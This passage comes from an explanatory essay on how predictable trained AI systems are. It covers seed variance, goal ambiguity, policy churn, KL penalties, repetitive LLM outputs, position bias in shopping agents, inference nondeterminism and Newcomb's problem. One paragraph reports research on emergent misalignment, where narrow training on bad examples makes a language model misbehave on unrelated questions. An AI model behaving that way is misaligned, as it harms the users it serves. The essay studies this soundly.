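*Characterizing Implicit Bias in Terms of Optimization Geometry* (Gunasekar, Lee and colleagues, 2018) gives the general rule for linear models like this one. If gradient descent reaches a perfect solution, that solution is the one closest to the starting point, whatever the step size. Other training methods have other biases. One multiplies the weights instead of adding to them, so in this example it preserves their ratio. From (0.75, 0.25), it ends at (1.5, 0.5), while gradient descent ends at (1.25, 0.75). Another,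 coordinate descent, changes only the weight with the steepest slope. The slopes here are always equal, so the method needs a tie-breaking rule. If it always picks the first weight, it goes from (0, 0) to (2, 0).

The starting point of a fit can greatly change a forecast. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, fitted a standard epidemic model to simulated data from the early days of an outbreak. The model has two unknowns, the transmission rate β and the number of days D a person stays infectious, but early infections reveal only the growth rate, β − 1/D. A transmission rate of 0.3 with 10 infectious days gives a growth rate of 0.2 per day, and so does a rate of 0.7 with 2 infectious days. The first pair implies that about 30% of the population will be infected at the peak, and the second about 5%. The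 pair the fitting program returned depended on its starting value of D.

### Retraining with another random seed

D'Amour and colleagues call a training procedure underspecified if it can return many models that do equally well on new data of the same kind as the training data. Researchers can test for this by training a model several times and changing only the random seed, the number from which a program generates its random choices. The seed typically determines the order of the training examples and some or all of the initial weights.

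In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) trained 100 copies of the language model BERT to judge whether one sentence implies another. All the copies began with the same pretrained weights, apart from a small final layer. Every copy scored between 83.6% and 84.8% on sentences like those in training. But on pairs with the subject and object swapped, such as "the doctor visited the lawyer" and "the lawyer visited the doctor," accuracy ranged from 0% to 66%. Even on the familiar sentences, two copies gave different answers about 7% of the time, despite their nearly identical scores.

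D'Amour and colleagues found the same pattern in image recognition, medical imaging and other fields. They trained 50 copies of an image classifier. Across the copies, accuracy had a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points on ordinary photographs and 2.4 points on heavily pixelated ones. Knowing which copy did best on ordinary photographs hardly helped to predict which would do best on the altered ones.

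These models are old and small, but recent ones can vary in the same way. In *Fairness Beyond a Single Run*, Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and Parthasarathy (2026) trained a speech-recognition system six times, with different random seeds. Its word error rate varied by 0.04 percentage points on recordings like those in training, but by 8.57 points on a different collection. The run with the lowest error rate on the familiar recordings had the highest on the others. Every run started from identical weights, so the differences arose during training. Most of the variation in the study's main fairness measure remained when the researchers switched off dropout, which randomly disables parts of a network during training. The main cause is therefore probably the order of the training examples, although the researchers didn't rule out small differences in how the hardware adds numbers.

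More training data reduced the effect of the random seed relative to that of compression. With 460 hours of speech, changing the seed had a larger effect than changing how much the system compressed the audio in 23 of 30 comparisons. With 960 hours of more varied speech, that number fell to 6.

Differences between training runs can be more visible in robots. In *From 12 to 200 Demonstrations* (2026), two copies of a robot-arm policy learned from the same 100 demonstrations with different random seeds. The first completed the task in 6 of 10 attempts. The second failed all 10, then failed another 10 in a second test. With 200 demonstrations, the second seed produced a policy that succeeded in 7 of 10 attempts, but the same policy succeeded in only 2 of 10 in a retest six days later. Some of the variation therefore comes from testing rather than training, and ten attempts are too few to separate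 the two precisely.

The random seed can affect results more than the objective does. In *Why2Speak* (2026), results varied more between runs with the same reward function than between two different reward functions. One measured effect was positive for two seeds and negative for the third.

Other agents vary much less. *MLToolBench* (2026) reports three training runs of a language-model agent that uses software tools to develop machine-learning systems. The resulting agents succeeded on 46.8% to 48.8% of familiar kinds of tasks and 42% to 44% of unfamiliar ones. All three runs began from the same partly trained model, which may have limited the seed's effect. Similar success rates also don't establish similar behavior, since the agents could have succeeded on different tasks or by different methods.

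Language models trained on the same data can grow less alike for a period early in training, even as they all get better at predicting text. *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) found this by comparing the next-word probabilities of models from *PolyPythias* (2025), a collection with ten training runs at each of five sizes. Larger models later became more similar again, but the smallest ended about as far apart as they had begun. Predictions varied least between seeds for common words and grammatical words like "the", and most for rare words. The trend with size is encouraging for anyone trying to predict a model's behavior, but the largest model tested had 410 million weights, far fewer than current systems have, so the trend doesn't show how much variation remains in those systems.

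### Earlier training as a starting point

Developers usually train a system in stages, each starting from the weights the previous stage produced. Suppose the two-weight model starts at (0, 0) and first learns a task that requires only w1 = 1. Gradient descent takes it to (1, 0). If it then learns the task that requires w1 + w2 = 2, it ends at (1.5, 0.5) instead of (1, 1). If it learns the tasks in the opposite order, it reaches (1, 1) after the first and stays there, because (1, 1) already satisfies w1 = 1.

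Training can also leave an agent's goal ambiguous. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) defines a training environment as ambiguous between two goals if both have the same optimal policies in every situation that training covers. An agent trained only in mazes where it had to find a red cross could be looking for crosses, red things, or red crosses. These goals earn the same rewards in training, but they can lead to different behavior in a maze with a blue cross and a red ring.

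In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained 108 agents to find one colored shape, or one and then another, and then put each agent in mazes with pairs of objects. The agents' preferences were mostly consistent, even though nothing in training had rewarded them for preferring one object of a pair to the other. The researchers gave every object a score based on three quarters of the pairs. In about 90% of the remaining pairs, the scores correctly predicted which object an agent would reach more often.

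The agents' preferences tended to depend more on shape than color, a known bias of their type of network. The agents also kept some preference for the first goal after training on the second. Brown and Young then built a simple model of how such preferences develop. It describes each agent with ten numbers, and each stage of training moves those numbers approximately to the nearest point that satisfies the new goal, much as gradient descent does with the two weights. Once fitted to agents with one stage of training, the model could predict the preferences of agents with two.

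A predictor can therefore learn a lot about an agent's tie-breaking from its training history, at least in a simple maze. Brown and Young trained only one agent per sequence of goals, so they couldn't measure how much the random seed mattered. But if the seed had mattered more than everything else, predictions from the training history alone would have failed. The order of the goals had a real effect, but a version of the model that ignored order did almost as well.

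Related evidence comes from emergent misalignment, in which training a language model on a narrow set of bad examples makes it misbehave on unrelated questions. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) varied the learning schedule to look for runs that fit the narrow examples as well but behaved better elsewhere. They found no strong cases, but the model's internal activity on the test questions before this training helped predict its answers afterwards. Here, knowing the starting model was more useful for prediction than knowing the details of the schedule.

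### Preferences that change with every update

An agent's tie-breaking can also depend on exactly when its training stopped. Some agents learn to estimate the value of every action and take the one with the highest estimate. In *The Phenomenon of Policy Churn*, Schaul, Barreto and colleagues (2022) found that when such agents were learning to play Atari video games, a single update of the network changed the highest-valued action in roughly 10% of situations. When they asked more than 50 researchers how many updates a change of that size would take, the median answer was 1,000.

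After the agents had stopped improving, their preferred action still changed in about 5% of situations with each update, even in Pong, where the agent was arguably playing perfectly. If these changes were independent, the preferred action would change at least once in about 40% of situations over ten updates. Someone who studied a slightly older copy of an agent could therefore predict the current agent's score accurately and still get many of its moves wrong.

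Small action gaps contribute to this churn because a slight change in the estimates can then reverse the agent's preference. Churn fell substantially when Schaul and colleagues used a training method that widens these gaps.

Near-ties alone aren't enough to cause churn. In a small game called Catch, the best policy has ties in most situations, yet when the values were calculated exactly, the policy hardly changed before settling. The Atari agents also weren't mainly switching between buttons that do the same thing. Schaul and colleagues think churn requires both a noisy learning process and a neural network, in which an update based on a few situations alters the estimates for all the others. When they replaced most of the network's learning with a simple linear model, churn dropped sharply. A follow-up, *Improving Deep Reinforcement Learning by Reducing the Chain Effect* (2024), describes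 how unintended changes in value estimates and in policies can reinforce each other.

Churn can help an agent learn, because it makes the agent try different actions. In many games, agents did well even without the random moves that programmers normally add. Churn ends when training ends, since the weights no longer change. A predictor then needs the released version, and can't safely substitute one saved a few updates earlier.

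### Identical taxis that fail differently

Knowing everything an agent does in one environment may not be enough to predict how it will act in another. Gross and colleagues trained 100 neural networks, each with a different seed, to imitate an optimal policy for a simulated taxi that had to complete five jobs without running out of fuel.

The researchers compared the policies using a program that checks every situation a policy can reach, rather than relying on sample journeys. Beginning at the starting situation, the program looks up the policy's action, follows every possible result, and repeats this for each new situation. The comparison showed that 82 of the 100 policies behaved identically and always completed all five jobs.

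To look for internal differences, the researchers ranked the inputs by how strongly a small change in each would affect a network's output. The rankings differed among the 82 networks.

The researchers then took five policies with different rankings and asked them to complete more jobs than in training. Their chances of success were:

| Policy | 5 jobs | 6 jobs | 7 jobs | 8 jobs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
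| 1 | 100% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| 2 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 23% |
| 3 | 100% | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| 4 | 100% | 87.5% | 17.6% | 0% |
| 5 | 100% | 100% | 94% | 0% |
| Majority vote of all five | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0% |

With nine jobs, all five policies failed every time, although the task was still possible. An observer who had checked every reachable situation in the five-job task would have had no behavioral evidence for preferring policy 2 to policy 3. The policies' internal rankings did differ, but the study didn't test whether those differences could predict which policy would fail first, and it covered only one small environment.

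Gross and colleagues also considered a looser policy that allows any action that at least one of the five would take. At least one way of choosing among the allowed actions completed even ten jobs with certainty. Finding it meant searching only 6,209 situations, compared with 72,064 in the full task. A designer could use this method to find a better policy, but would have to make the choices among allowed actions that the five policies left open.

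### Removing a tie with a reference policy

Designers can reduce the number of ties by changing the objective. One way is to judge a policy by its worst shortfall across situations instead of its average score. A courier who takes the ferry in rare floods loses very little on average but 8 points in a flood, so this objective would rate that policy poorly. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) proves that such an objective can prevent an agent from learning a goal that matches the intended one only in common situations. In the paper's experiments, training methods based on this idea were more reliable than the standard method, but didn't always find the policy with the smallest worst-case shortfall.

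Another way is to penalize the agent for departing from a reference policy, π\_ref, which is often the model as it was before the current stage of training. For a single decision, the agent then maximizes

Σ π(a) Q(a) − β Σ π(a) ln( π(a) / π\_ref(a) )

The first sum is the expected value of the agent's action. The second is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero if the agent's probabilities match those of the reference and grows as they move apart. The number β sets the strength of the penalty. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) derives the best policy in three steps:

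1. At the optimum, shifting a little probability from one action to another can't improve the total. Q(a) − β ln( π(a) / π\_ref(a) ) must therefore be the same for every action.
2. Rearranging gives ln π(a) = ln π\_ref(a) + Q(a)/β + a constant.
3. Taking exponentials gives π(a) ∝ π\_ref(a) × exp(Q(a)/β), and the constant makes the probabilities add up to 1.

*Advantage Matching* (2026) points out that only one such policy exists, because the objective is strictly concave. The same formula holds for agents that act over many steps, provided Q also includes the penalties on later steps.

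Suppose the reference takes the first of two actions with probability 0.9 and the second with probability 0.1. If the actions have equal value, the exponential is the same for both, so the agent keeps these probabilities. Without the penalty, any split between the two would be optimal.

Now suppose the second action is better by 0.01. An agent without a penalty would always take it. With a penalty, the result depends on β:

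| β | Probability of the first action |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.891 |
| 0.01 | 0.768 |
| 0.001 | 0.0004 |

At β = 0.1, the advantage multiplies the odds of the second action by only exp(0.1), or about 1.1. The advantage would have to be about 0.22 for the agent to take the second action half the time.

The drawback of removing the tie is that the agent will often take an action it values less. In the example with β = 0.1, the average loss is only about 0.009 when the second action is better by 0.01, and it never exceeds about 0.11 however much better the second action is. The agent will also never take an action that has zero probability under the reference, even if that action is by far the best.

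Penalizing a policy for moving away from a reference policy doesn't make the reference a good one. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) notes that such a penalty limits how far a policy moves but not in which direction. If the reference has a bad habit in situations where the habit doesn't change the reward, the agent will keep it. And if another seed would have produced a different reference, the seed still affects the outcome.

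To use the formula, a predictor has to know the reference policy, the penalty strength β and the differences in value between actions. When β is large, the prediction depends mostly on the reference policy. Errors in the estimated values matter more as β gets smaller. At β = 0.01, misjudging the difference in value between two actions by 0.01 changes their predicted odds by a factor of 2.7.

The formula predicts probabilities, so the next action may remain uncertain. Training may also stop short of the optimum, π\*. A policy π scores below π\* by β times the KL divergence of π from π\*. When β is 0.1, an agent that uses probabilities of 0.85 and 0.15 instead of 0.9 and 0.1 therefore loses only about 0.001. The penalty removes the exact tie by making one policy the best, but policies close to it score almost as well.

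Developers commonly use this penalty when training language models on problems with right and wrong answers. If every correct answer gets a reward of 1 and every wrong one gets 0, all the correct answers are tied. Suppose the reference gives probabilities of 0.06 and 0.02 to two correct answers and 0.92 to wrong ones. With β = 0.1, the trained model would give the correct answers probabilities of about 0.75 and 0.25, preserving their three-to-one ratio, and would almost never give a wrong one. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the penalty as a way to select one solution among the many that get the maximum reward.

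But some developers leave the penalty out. *Listwise Policy Optimization* (2026), for instance, mainly studies training with β set to zero. Without the penalty, the rewards don't determine how the model divides its probability among correct answers, so the training method does. According to *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), training for expected reward alone tends to concentrate the probability on a few outcomes.

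Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) found in *RL's Razor* that a model that learns from its own attempts tends to reach a solution close to the original model, even without an explicit penalty for moving away from it. The original model can therefore still help predict the result. Training on examples written by others can take the model much further away. Someone predicting a model's behavior who knows only that it earns full marks should therefore ask whether its developer used a penalty, and whether the model learned from its own answers or from someone else's.

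## How language models settle open-ended tasks

When asked for a metaphor about time, a language model could use any apt comparison, but most models compare time to a river. Anyone who knows this can usually predict the gist of the answer. Predicting the exact words is much harder, because they can depend on how a computer rounds its numbers.

A language model writes one token (a word or word fragment) at a time. At each step, it gives every token in its vocabulary a score and turns the scores into probabilities:

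p\_i = exp(ℓ\_i / T) / Σ\_j exp(ℓ\_j / T)

Here ℓ\_i is the score of token i and T is the temperature, which controls randomness much as it does in AlphaZero. The program running the model usually draws the next token at random with these probabilities. Suppose a model has to call a coin toss, and its score for "heads" is 0.405 higher than its score for "tails". It will answer "heads" 60% of the time at a temperature of 1, and 69% of the time at 0.5. As the temperature approaches zero, "heads" becomes certain. Researchers call this greedy decoding, because the model always outputs the most probable token.

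### Similar answers from different models

*Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) measured how much language models repeat themselves and one another. Earlier studies had often used narrow tests, such as asking a model for a random number or a name. Jiang and colleagues instead used 100 open-ended requests that people had made to a chatbot. They collected 50 answers to each request from each of more than 70 models, at a temperature of 1, and described 25 of the models in detail.

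A program compared the answers by converting each text into a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. Identical texts have a similarity of 1, while answers to unrelated requests typically score between 0.1 and 0.2. When one model answered the same request 50 times, the average similarity among its answers was above 0.8 in 79% of cases. Answers from two different models had an average similarity of 0.71 to 0.82, depending on the pair. Two models in Alibaba's Qwen family wrote the same motto for a social media page about success: "Empower Your Journey: Unlock Success, Build Wealth, Transform Yourself."

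Models repeat ideas across answers, but less than similarity scores suggest, because answers with different ideas can also score high. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) argued that answers to unrelated requests are a poor baseline, since any two answers to the same request share a subject and much of their vocabulary. They found that answers with different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief, typically have a similarity of 0.70 to 0.72. Between 20% and 32% of such pairs scored above 0.8, compared with 61% of all same-request pairs in one of the original experiments.

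For a predictor, it is more useful to count the ideas directly. Schaeffer and colleagues had a language model identify what each answer compared time to, both in answers from the original study and in new ones from 15 mostly newer models:

| Answers | Compare time to a river | Next most common comparison |
|---|---|---|
| 2,150 from the original study | 90.2% | Thief, 4.5% |
| 750 from the newer set of models | 80.5% | Sculptor, 18.4% |

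Among the 617 answers in the newer set that offered only one metaphor, 85.1% used the river. Schaeffer and colleagues found weaving in only 3.3% of the original answers they examined, although Jiang and colleagues had described two main groups of answers, one about rivers and the other about weavers. This correction makes answers to this prompt easier to predict, because there is one clear favorite instead of two.

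Time is an unusually easy topic to predict, however. When Schaeffer and colleagues tried twelve topics, including love, hope and the Internet, each model's answers varied least for time. Across all twelve, the most common idea for a topic accounted for 39% of answers, or 48% of those that the language model sorting them could assign to an idea. Asking a model to write as a poet known for startling imagery, or to avoid the metaphor that most models would produce, lowered the 48% figure to about 35%.

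Neither study establishes that models' answers are more alike than people's. People have compared time to a river since Heraclitus, and many of them might give the same answer. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human answers online for comparison, but suspected that language models had written most of the responses.

Training may be partly responsible for the repetition. Jiang and colleagues had 25 people rate each of 750 answers, and people often rated different answers to a request about equally highly. The scores of reward models, which developers use to score answers during training, agreed less with people's ratings when people considered the answers similar in quality. A reward model can therefore score one answer higher where people would have called a tie, and training then favors that answer. Jiang and colleagues didn't test whether this caused the repetition, and they mention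 shared training data and training on other models' output as other possible causes.

### Picking a product by its position

Models are less alike when they pick from a list or a page. In *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025) built a mock online store that showed eight products in two rows of four. They asked each model to buy a good product for a typical person and gave no particular requirements. For each of eight kinds of product, from toothpaste to washing machines, they generated 500 versions of the page, shuffling the positions and varying the prices, ratings and review counts.

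They then fitted a formula like the one for tokens, in which a product's score is the sum of contributions from its position, price and other features. For GPT-4.1, being in the top row adds 1.045 to the score and being in the first column adds 1.122. A product at the top left is therefore exp(2.167), or 8.7, times as likely to be GPT-4.1's choice as an identical one at the bottom right. The same calculation gives each model's favorite position when all eight products are identical:

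| Model | Favorite position | Probability (chance is 12.5%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | Top row, first column | 37% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Top row, second column | 27% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Top row, third column | 20% |

Someone who knows the model can therefore predict its choice considerably better than chance. But someone who predicted that Claude Sonnet 4 would choose GPT-4.1's favorite position would be right only 11% of the time, slightly less often than with a random guess.

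Position affects a model's choice even when the products aren't tied. Doubling a product's price lowers its score for GPT-4.1 by 1.12, and moving it from the bottom row to the top offsets nearly all of that. Claude Sonnet 4 gives the top row slightly more weight relative to price. Even a predictor who correctly identifies the best product can't assume that the model will buy it. When one product had a rating 0.1 stars higher than seven otherwise identical ones, GPT-4.1 chose a different product about 15% of the time and Claude Sonnet 4 about 29% of the time.

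Telling the models to ignore position made little difference. The effect of position also persisted when Allouah and colleagues replaced the web page with a plain list. In that test, Gemini 2.5 Flash favored the third item, and the other two models favored the first. Updates can change these preferences without warning. A preview version of Gemini 2.5 Flash preferred the bottom row, but the official release preferred the top.

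A language model that seems to favor a position may instead favor a label. *Seeing Like a Shopper* (2026) notes that language models tend to favor particular option labels in multiple-choice questions. If the products on a shelf are labeled A, B and C from left to right, a model that favors the letter A will seem to favor the left. The study separates the two effects for models that shop from pictures of shelves. The difference matters for prediction because relabeling the products would change the choice only if the model favors a label.

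In a market, the order in which offers arrive can also matter. *Magentic Marketplace* (2025) describes a simulated market in which some AI agents buy meals or hire contractors for customers, and others represent the businesses. The study found that buying agents were biased toward the first proposal they received. Most models also contacted only a few of the businesses their searches returned, although Gemini 2.5 Flash contacted all of them. To predict a purchase in such a market, one might need to know which business replies fastest, which is unrelated to the customer's preferences.

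### How rounding changes a word

Computers store most numbers only approximately, so the order in which they add numbers can affect the result. Developers often run language models in BF16, a 16-bit format so coarse that the next number it can represent after 1 is about 1.0078. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, give the example of adding 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1:

- If the computer adds the two small numbers first, it gets about 0.0043. Adding 1 makes about 1.0043, which rounds up to 1.0078.
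- If it adds 0.0016 to 1 first, it gets 1.0016, which rounds down to 1. Adding 0.0027 makes 1.0027, which also rounds down to 1.

With 32-bit numbers, both orders give the same result in this example, although the last digit can still differ in other sums.

Each token's score comes from an enormous number of such additions, so a different order can change the scores slightly. This rarely matters when one token is far ahead, but it can reverse a near-tie. In one of Yuan and colleagues' examples, a model answered the same question twice with greedy decoding. The two answers were identical up to a point where the model gave its leading tokens these probabilities:

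| Token | First answer | Second answer |
|---|---|---|
| know | 49.75% | 46.64% |
| have | 43.91% | 46.65% |

The model therefore wrote "know" in the first answer and "have" in the second. The difference between two tokens' scores is the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities, so the difference between these two shrank from ln(49.75/43.91), or about 0.125, to almost exactly zero. Neighboring BF16 numbers between 16 and 32 are also 0.125 apart, so rounding one score differently by a single step might have been enough to cause this change.

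Once one token differs, the model continues from a different text, and the answers can grow further apart. To find out how much this matters, Yuan and colleagues tested four models with greedy decoding on 12 setups, combining two types of graphics chip, two numbers of chips and three batch sizes (the number of requests that the computer processes together). On 30 problems from AIME, a mathematics competition, the standard deviations across the 12 setups were:

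| Model | Accuracy, BF16 | Answer length, BF16 | Both, 32-bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 9.15 points | 9,190 tokens | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 4.60 points | 9,349 tokens | 0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 1.71 points | 211 tokens | 0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 1.92 points | 119 tokens | 0 |

The two DeepSeek models write out long chains of reasoning, which gives small differences more opportunities to spread. Their answers could also run to 32,768 tokens, compared with 2,048 for the other two models, so the lengths could vary more. With only 30 problems, each was worth 3.3 points, so a standard deviation of 9.15 points amounts to fewer than three problems.

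In BF16, on a larger set of 500 mathematics problems, the first model's accuracy had a standard deviation of only about 1 point across setups, even though its answers differed between setups on more than 90% of the problems. Someone who ran the model on one setup could therefore have predicted its total score on another quite accurately, but not the text of most answers.

With 32-bit numbers, the first model's answers differed on only 2.2% of these problems. But 32-bit calculation takes about twice as much memory and time as BF16. Yuan and colleagues propose storing the model's weights in 16 bits and converting them to 32 bits just before each calculation. This used 34% less memory than the full 32-bit version, and fewer than 3.4% of answers differed.

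### Why a busy server gives different answers

Yuan and colleagues changed the setup deliberately, but a model can also give different answers on the same server. A common explanation, which Yuan and colleagues share, is that the many parts of a graphics chip work in parallel and don't always finish in the same order, so the order of addition changes from run to run. If so, this is much like what happens with Stockfish's threads.

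Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) argues that this explanation is mostly wrong for language models. A chip that repeats the same matrix multiplication 1,000 times gets the same result each time, and the calculations that produce a model's text rarely depend on which part of the chip finishes first. The main cause is the batch size, which is the number of requests a server processes together to save time. Batch size affects how the software splits up long sums, so the answer to one person's question can depend on how many other people are using the server, which that person cannot know.

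Thinking Machines Lab asked a large Qwen model to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times with greedy decoding, stopping each answer after 1,000 tokens. The model produced 80 different answers, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All 1,000 had the same first 102 tokens, including Feynman's date of birth. They first differed on his birthplace, which 992 gave as "Queens, New York" and eight gave as "New York City". Predicting the most common result would therefore be right 99.2% of the time for the birthplace but only 7.8% of the time for the whole answer.

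The solution is to make the software add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. When Thinking Machines Lab did this, all 1,000 answers were identical. In a speed test with a smaller model, 1,000 requests took 55 seconds instead of 26, and an improved version took 42. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes adding this approach to SGLang, a widely used program for running language models.

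A predictor can work out where rounding is likely to matter. If only two tokens have a realistic chance, and an error changes the difference between their scores by a small amount δ, the probability p of either token changes by about

p(1 − p)δ

An error of 0.1 in a token's logit, the score a model converts into a probability, changes a probability of 0.5 by about 0.025 but a probability of 0.99 by only about 0.001. Fu, Martínez and colleagues (2026) found this pattern in *Beyond Reproducibility*, where they ran four models on four types of chip and repeated each test 50 times with different requests in the rest of the batch. Probabilities between 0.1 and 0.9 varied noticeably, while those close to 0 or 1 hardly changed. The variation was similar in size across all the models and chips, and across versions of one model with between 270 million and 12 billion weights.

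Fu and colleagues suggest that a single run may therefore be enough to estimate how reproducible an answer is. A predictor would look for tokens whose closest alternatives have similar probabilities, much as it would for small action gaps. Short answers with few such tokens are the safest to predict. The safest batch size is less clear. Variation increased with batch size in Fu and colleagues' tests of batches of 2 to 16, but Yuan and colleagues found more variation in smaller batches when they compared sizes from 8 to 32.

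### What each level of access lets a predictor foresee

Someone who has only the prompt can predict what it requires and the habits that many models share. For a metaphor about time, a river is a good guess. When a shopping agent picks from eight identical products, the top row is a good guess, because Allouah and colleagues estimate that all three models choose it with a probability of 59% to 77%. The column is much harder to predict without knowing which model the agent uses.

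A predictor with access to another model of the same kind can run the prompt on it many times and count how often each idea appears. This works better the more similar the models' answers are. For each request, Jiang and colleagues pooled 1,250 answers from 25 models and found the 50 that were most alike. These came from about eight models on average. They would all have come from one model if every model had its own distinctive way of answering. Schaeffer and colleagues calculated that they would have come from about 22 if the answers had carried no trace of which model wrote them. Another model is therefore a useful but imperfect substitute. It is a poor guide to position effects, which can reverse even between versions of the same model. Copies that differ only in their training seed can also behave differently.

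A predictor with the model's weights can calculate the probability of every possible next token, and multiply the probabilities of an answer's tokens to get the probability of the whole answer. These probabilities are accurate, but if the model draws its tokens at random, the predictor can seldom identify which answer it will give. If each token in a 100-token answer has a probability of 0.9, the whole answer has a probability of 0.9¹⁰⁰, or about 0.003%. If the model uses greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable next token, the predictor can do the same to generate the answer the model will most likely give, and mark the near-ties where rounding could change it.

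Even then, the company running the model may not run it as its developer intended. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) reports that, at some companies offering Kimi K2, the model's use of software tools was only 61% to 72% similar to that of a reference version. The paper also describes a bug in Anthropic's service that kept the most likely tokens from appearing and went unnoticed for weeks.

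Random draws stop being an obstacle once the predictor also has the random seed. Many programs draw a token by adding a random number g\_i to each score and taking the token with the highest total:

ℓ\_i + T · g\_i

The random numbers follow a distribution that gives each token the highest total with exactly the intended probability. In the coin-toss example, suppose the scores are 0.405 for "heads" and 0 for "tails". If the seed produces random numbers of 0.1 for "heads" and 0.9 for "tails", the totals at a temperature of 1 are 0.505 and 0.9, so the model outputs "tails". Anyone who has the weights and the seed can do the same calculation. A rounding error would have to change the difference between the totals by almost 0.4 to reverse the answer.

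Karvonen and colleagues tested a way to check whether a company is running the model it claims to run. A verifier with the same weights, settings and seed recalculates each token and compares it with the one the company sent. More than 98% of the tokens matched, and where they could differ, there were usually only two or three possibilities. Unlike someone predicting in advance, the verifier sees the company's text up to each token, so one mismatch doesn't affect the next comparison. If each token independently had a 98% chance of matching, someone predicting 100 tokens in advance would get them all right only 13% of the time.

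The remaining mismatches come from rounding. To remove them, the predictor needs the same type of chip and the same software, and the software must add numbers in an order that doesn't depend on the batch size. Karvonen and colleagues note that a verifier could then run the model once and check that every token is identical. But they expect that most verifiers will have to tolerate some mismatches, because companies use different chips and write their own software to run the models faster.

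## Predicting agents that randomize in Newcomb's problem

Someone who has a language model's weights and random seed can predict its random draws. If an agent's draws come from a source nobody can predict, a predictor can know only their probabilities. In some situations, what the predictor does with those probabilities determines how much the agent earns. Decision theorists usually study such situations through Newcomb's problem, which the physicist William Newcomb devised and the philosopher Robert Nozick first published in 1969.

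An agent faces a transparent box holding $1,000 and an opaque box holding either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent may take the opaque box alone or both boxes. A predictor has already examined the agent and put the million in the opaque box only if it expected the agent to take that box alone. The agent knows how the predictor works and that it is usually right.

| | Predictor expected one box | Predictor expected both |
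|---|---|---|
| Agent takes the opaque box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Agent takes both | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Evidential decision theory judges an act by the results one should expect on learning that the agent has taken it. Neal (2026), in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, calculates that if the predictor is right with probability R whichever act the agent takes, taking one box is worth $1,000,000R on average and taking both is worth $1,000 + $1,000,000(1 − R). When R is 0.9, these values are $900,000 and $101,000. Taking one box is better whenever R is above 0.5005.

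Under causal decision theory, an agent evaluates an act only by its effects. The agent's choice cannot change what is already in the opaque box, so taking both boxes earns $1,000 more than taking only the opaque box, whether that box is full or empty.

A predictor who knows which theory the agent follows can easily predict its choice, because neither theory ranks the two options equally. Prediction becomes harder if the agent chooses at random.

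### Four responses to a mixed strategy

Suppose the agent takes one box with probability p and both with probability 1 − p, using a draw that the predictor can't foresee. The predictor knows p, and fills the opaque box with probability q(p). The agent takes the opaque box either way, and adds the $1,000 only when it takes both, so its average payoff is

u(p) = 1,000,000 q(p) + 1,000(1 − p)

Nozick stipulated that the predictor leaves the opaque box empty if it expects the agent to randomize. For any p strictly between 0 and 1, q(p) is then zero and the payoff is only

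u(p) = 1,000(1 − p)

An agent that takes one box 99.9% of the time earns an average of $1, while one that always does so earns $1,000,000.

A predictor that only tries to be right as often as possible would bet on the more likely act, filling the box whenever p is above one half. *Cheating Omega*, an online essay named after the predictor in many versions of the problem, exploits this. Its narrator tosses two quantum coins and takes both boxes only if both land tails, so p is 3/4. For any p above one half,

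u(p) = 1,000,000 + 1,000(1 − p)

Flipping the two coins therefore earns $1,000,250 on average. The average payoff approaches $1,000,500 as p falls toward one half. The trick also works against a less accurate predictor. If the predictor reverses 1% of its decisions at random, taking one box earns $990,000 on average and flipping the two coins earns $990,250.

When p, the probability that the agent takes one box, is exactly one half, the predictor must break a tie. If it does so by leaving the box empty, the agent earns only $500 on average, and no value of p is best, because any p above one half earns less than a slightly smaller one that is still above one half. The agent's average earnings approach $1,000,500 as p falls toward one half, and to come within $1 of that limit, it must take one box between 50% and 50.1% of the time. The predictor can then know the agent's probabilities almost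 exactly and still predict its choice barely better than chance.

Another response is to fill the box with probability p, an idea that Neal credits to the computer scientist Scott Aaronson. The payoff becomes

u(p) = 1,000,000p + 1,000(1 − p) = 1,000 + 999,000p

This rises steadily with p, so the agent does best by always taking one box.

Neal analyzes a predictor that runs three simulations of the agent and fills the box if most of them take one box. If each simulation makes its own independent draw with the same p, the best p follows in three steps:

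1. Exactly two simulations take one box with probability 3p²(1 − p), and all three do so with probability p³. Adding these gives q(p) = 3p² − 2p³.
2. The payoff is therefore u(p) = 1,000,000(3p² − 2p³) + 1,000(1 − p), and its slope is 6,000,000p(1 − p) − 1,000.
3. The slope is zero when p(1 − p) = 1/6,000. The solution that maximizes the payoff is p ≈ 0.99983.

At this p, the agent takes both boxes about once in 6,000 times, which adds about 17 cents to its average payoff. The chance that most of the simulations take both is about 1 in 12 million, which lowers the average payoff by about 8 cents. The agent therefore gains about 8 cents on average compared with always taking one box.

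| Predictor's response | Best p | Agent's payoff | Predictor's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the box empty for randomizers | 1 | $1,000,000 | 100% |
| Fill it if p is above one half | Just above 0.5 | Just under $1,000,500 | Just over 50% |
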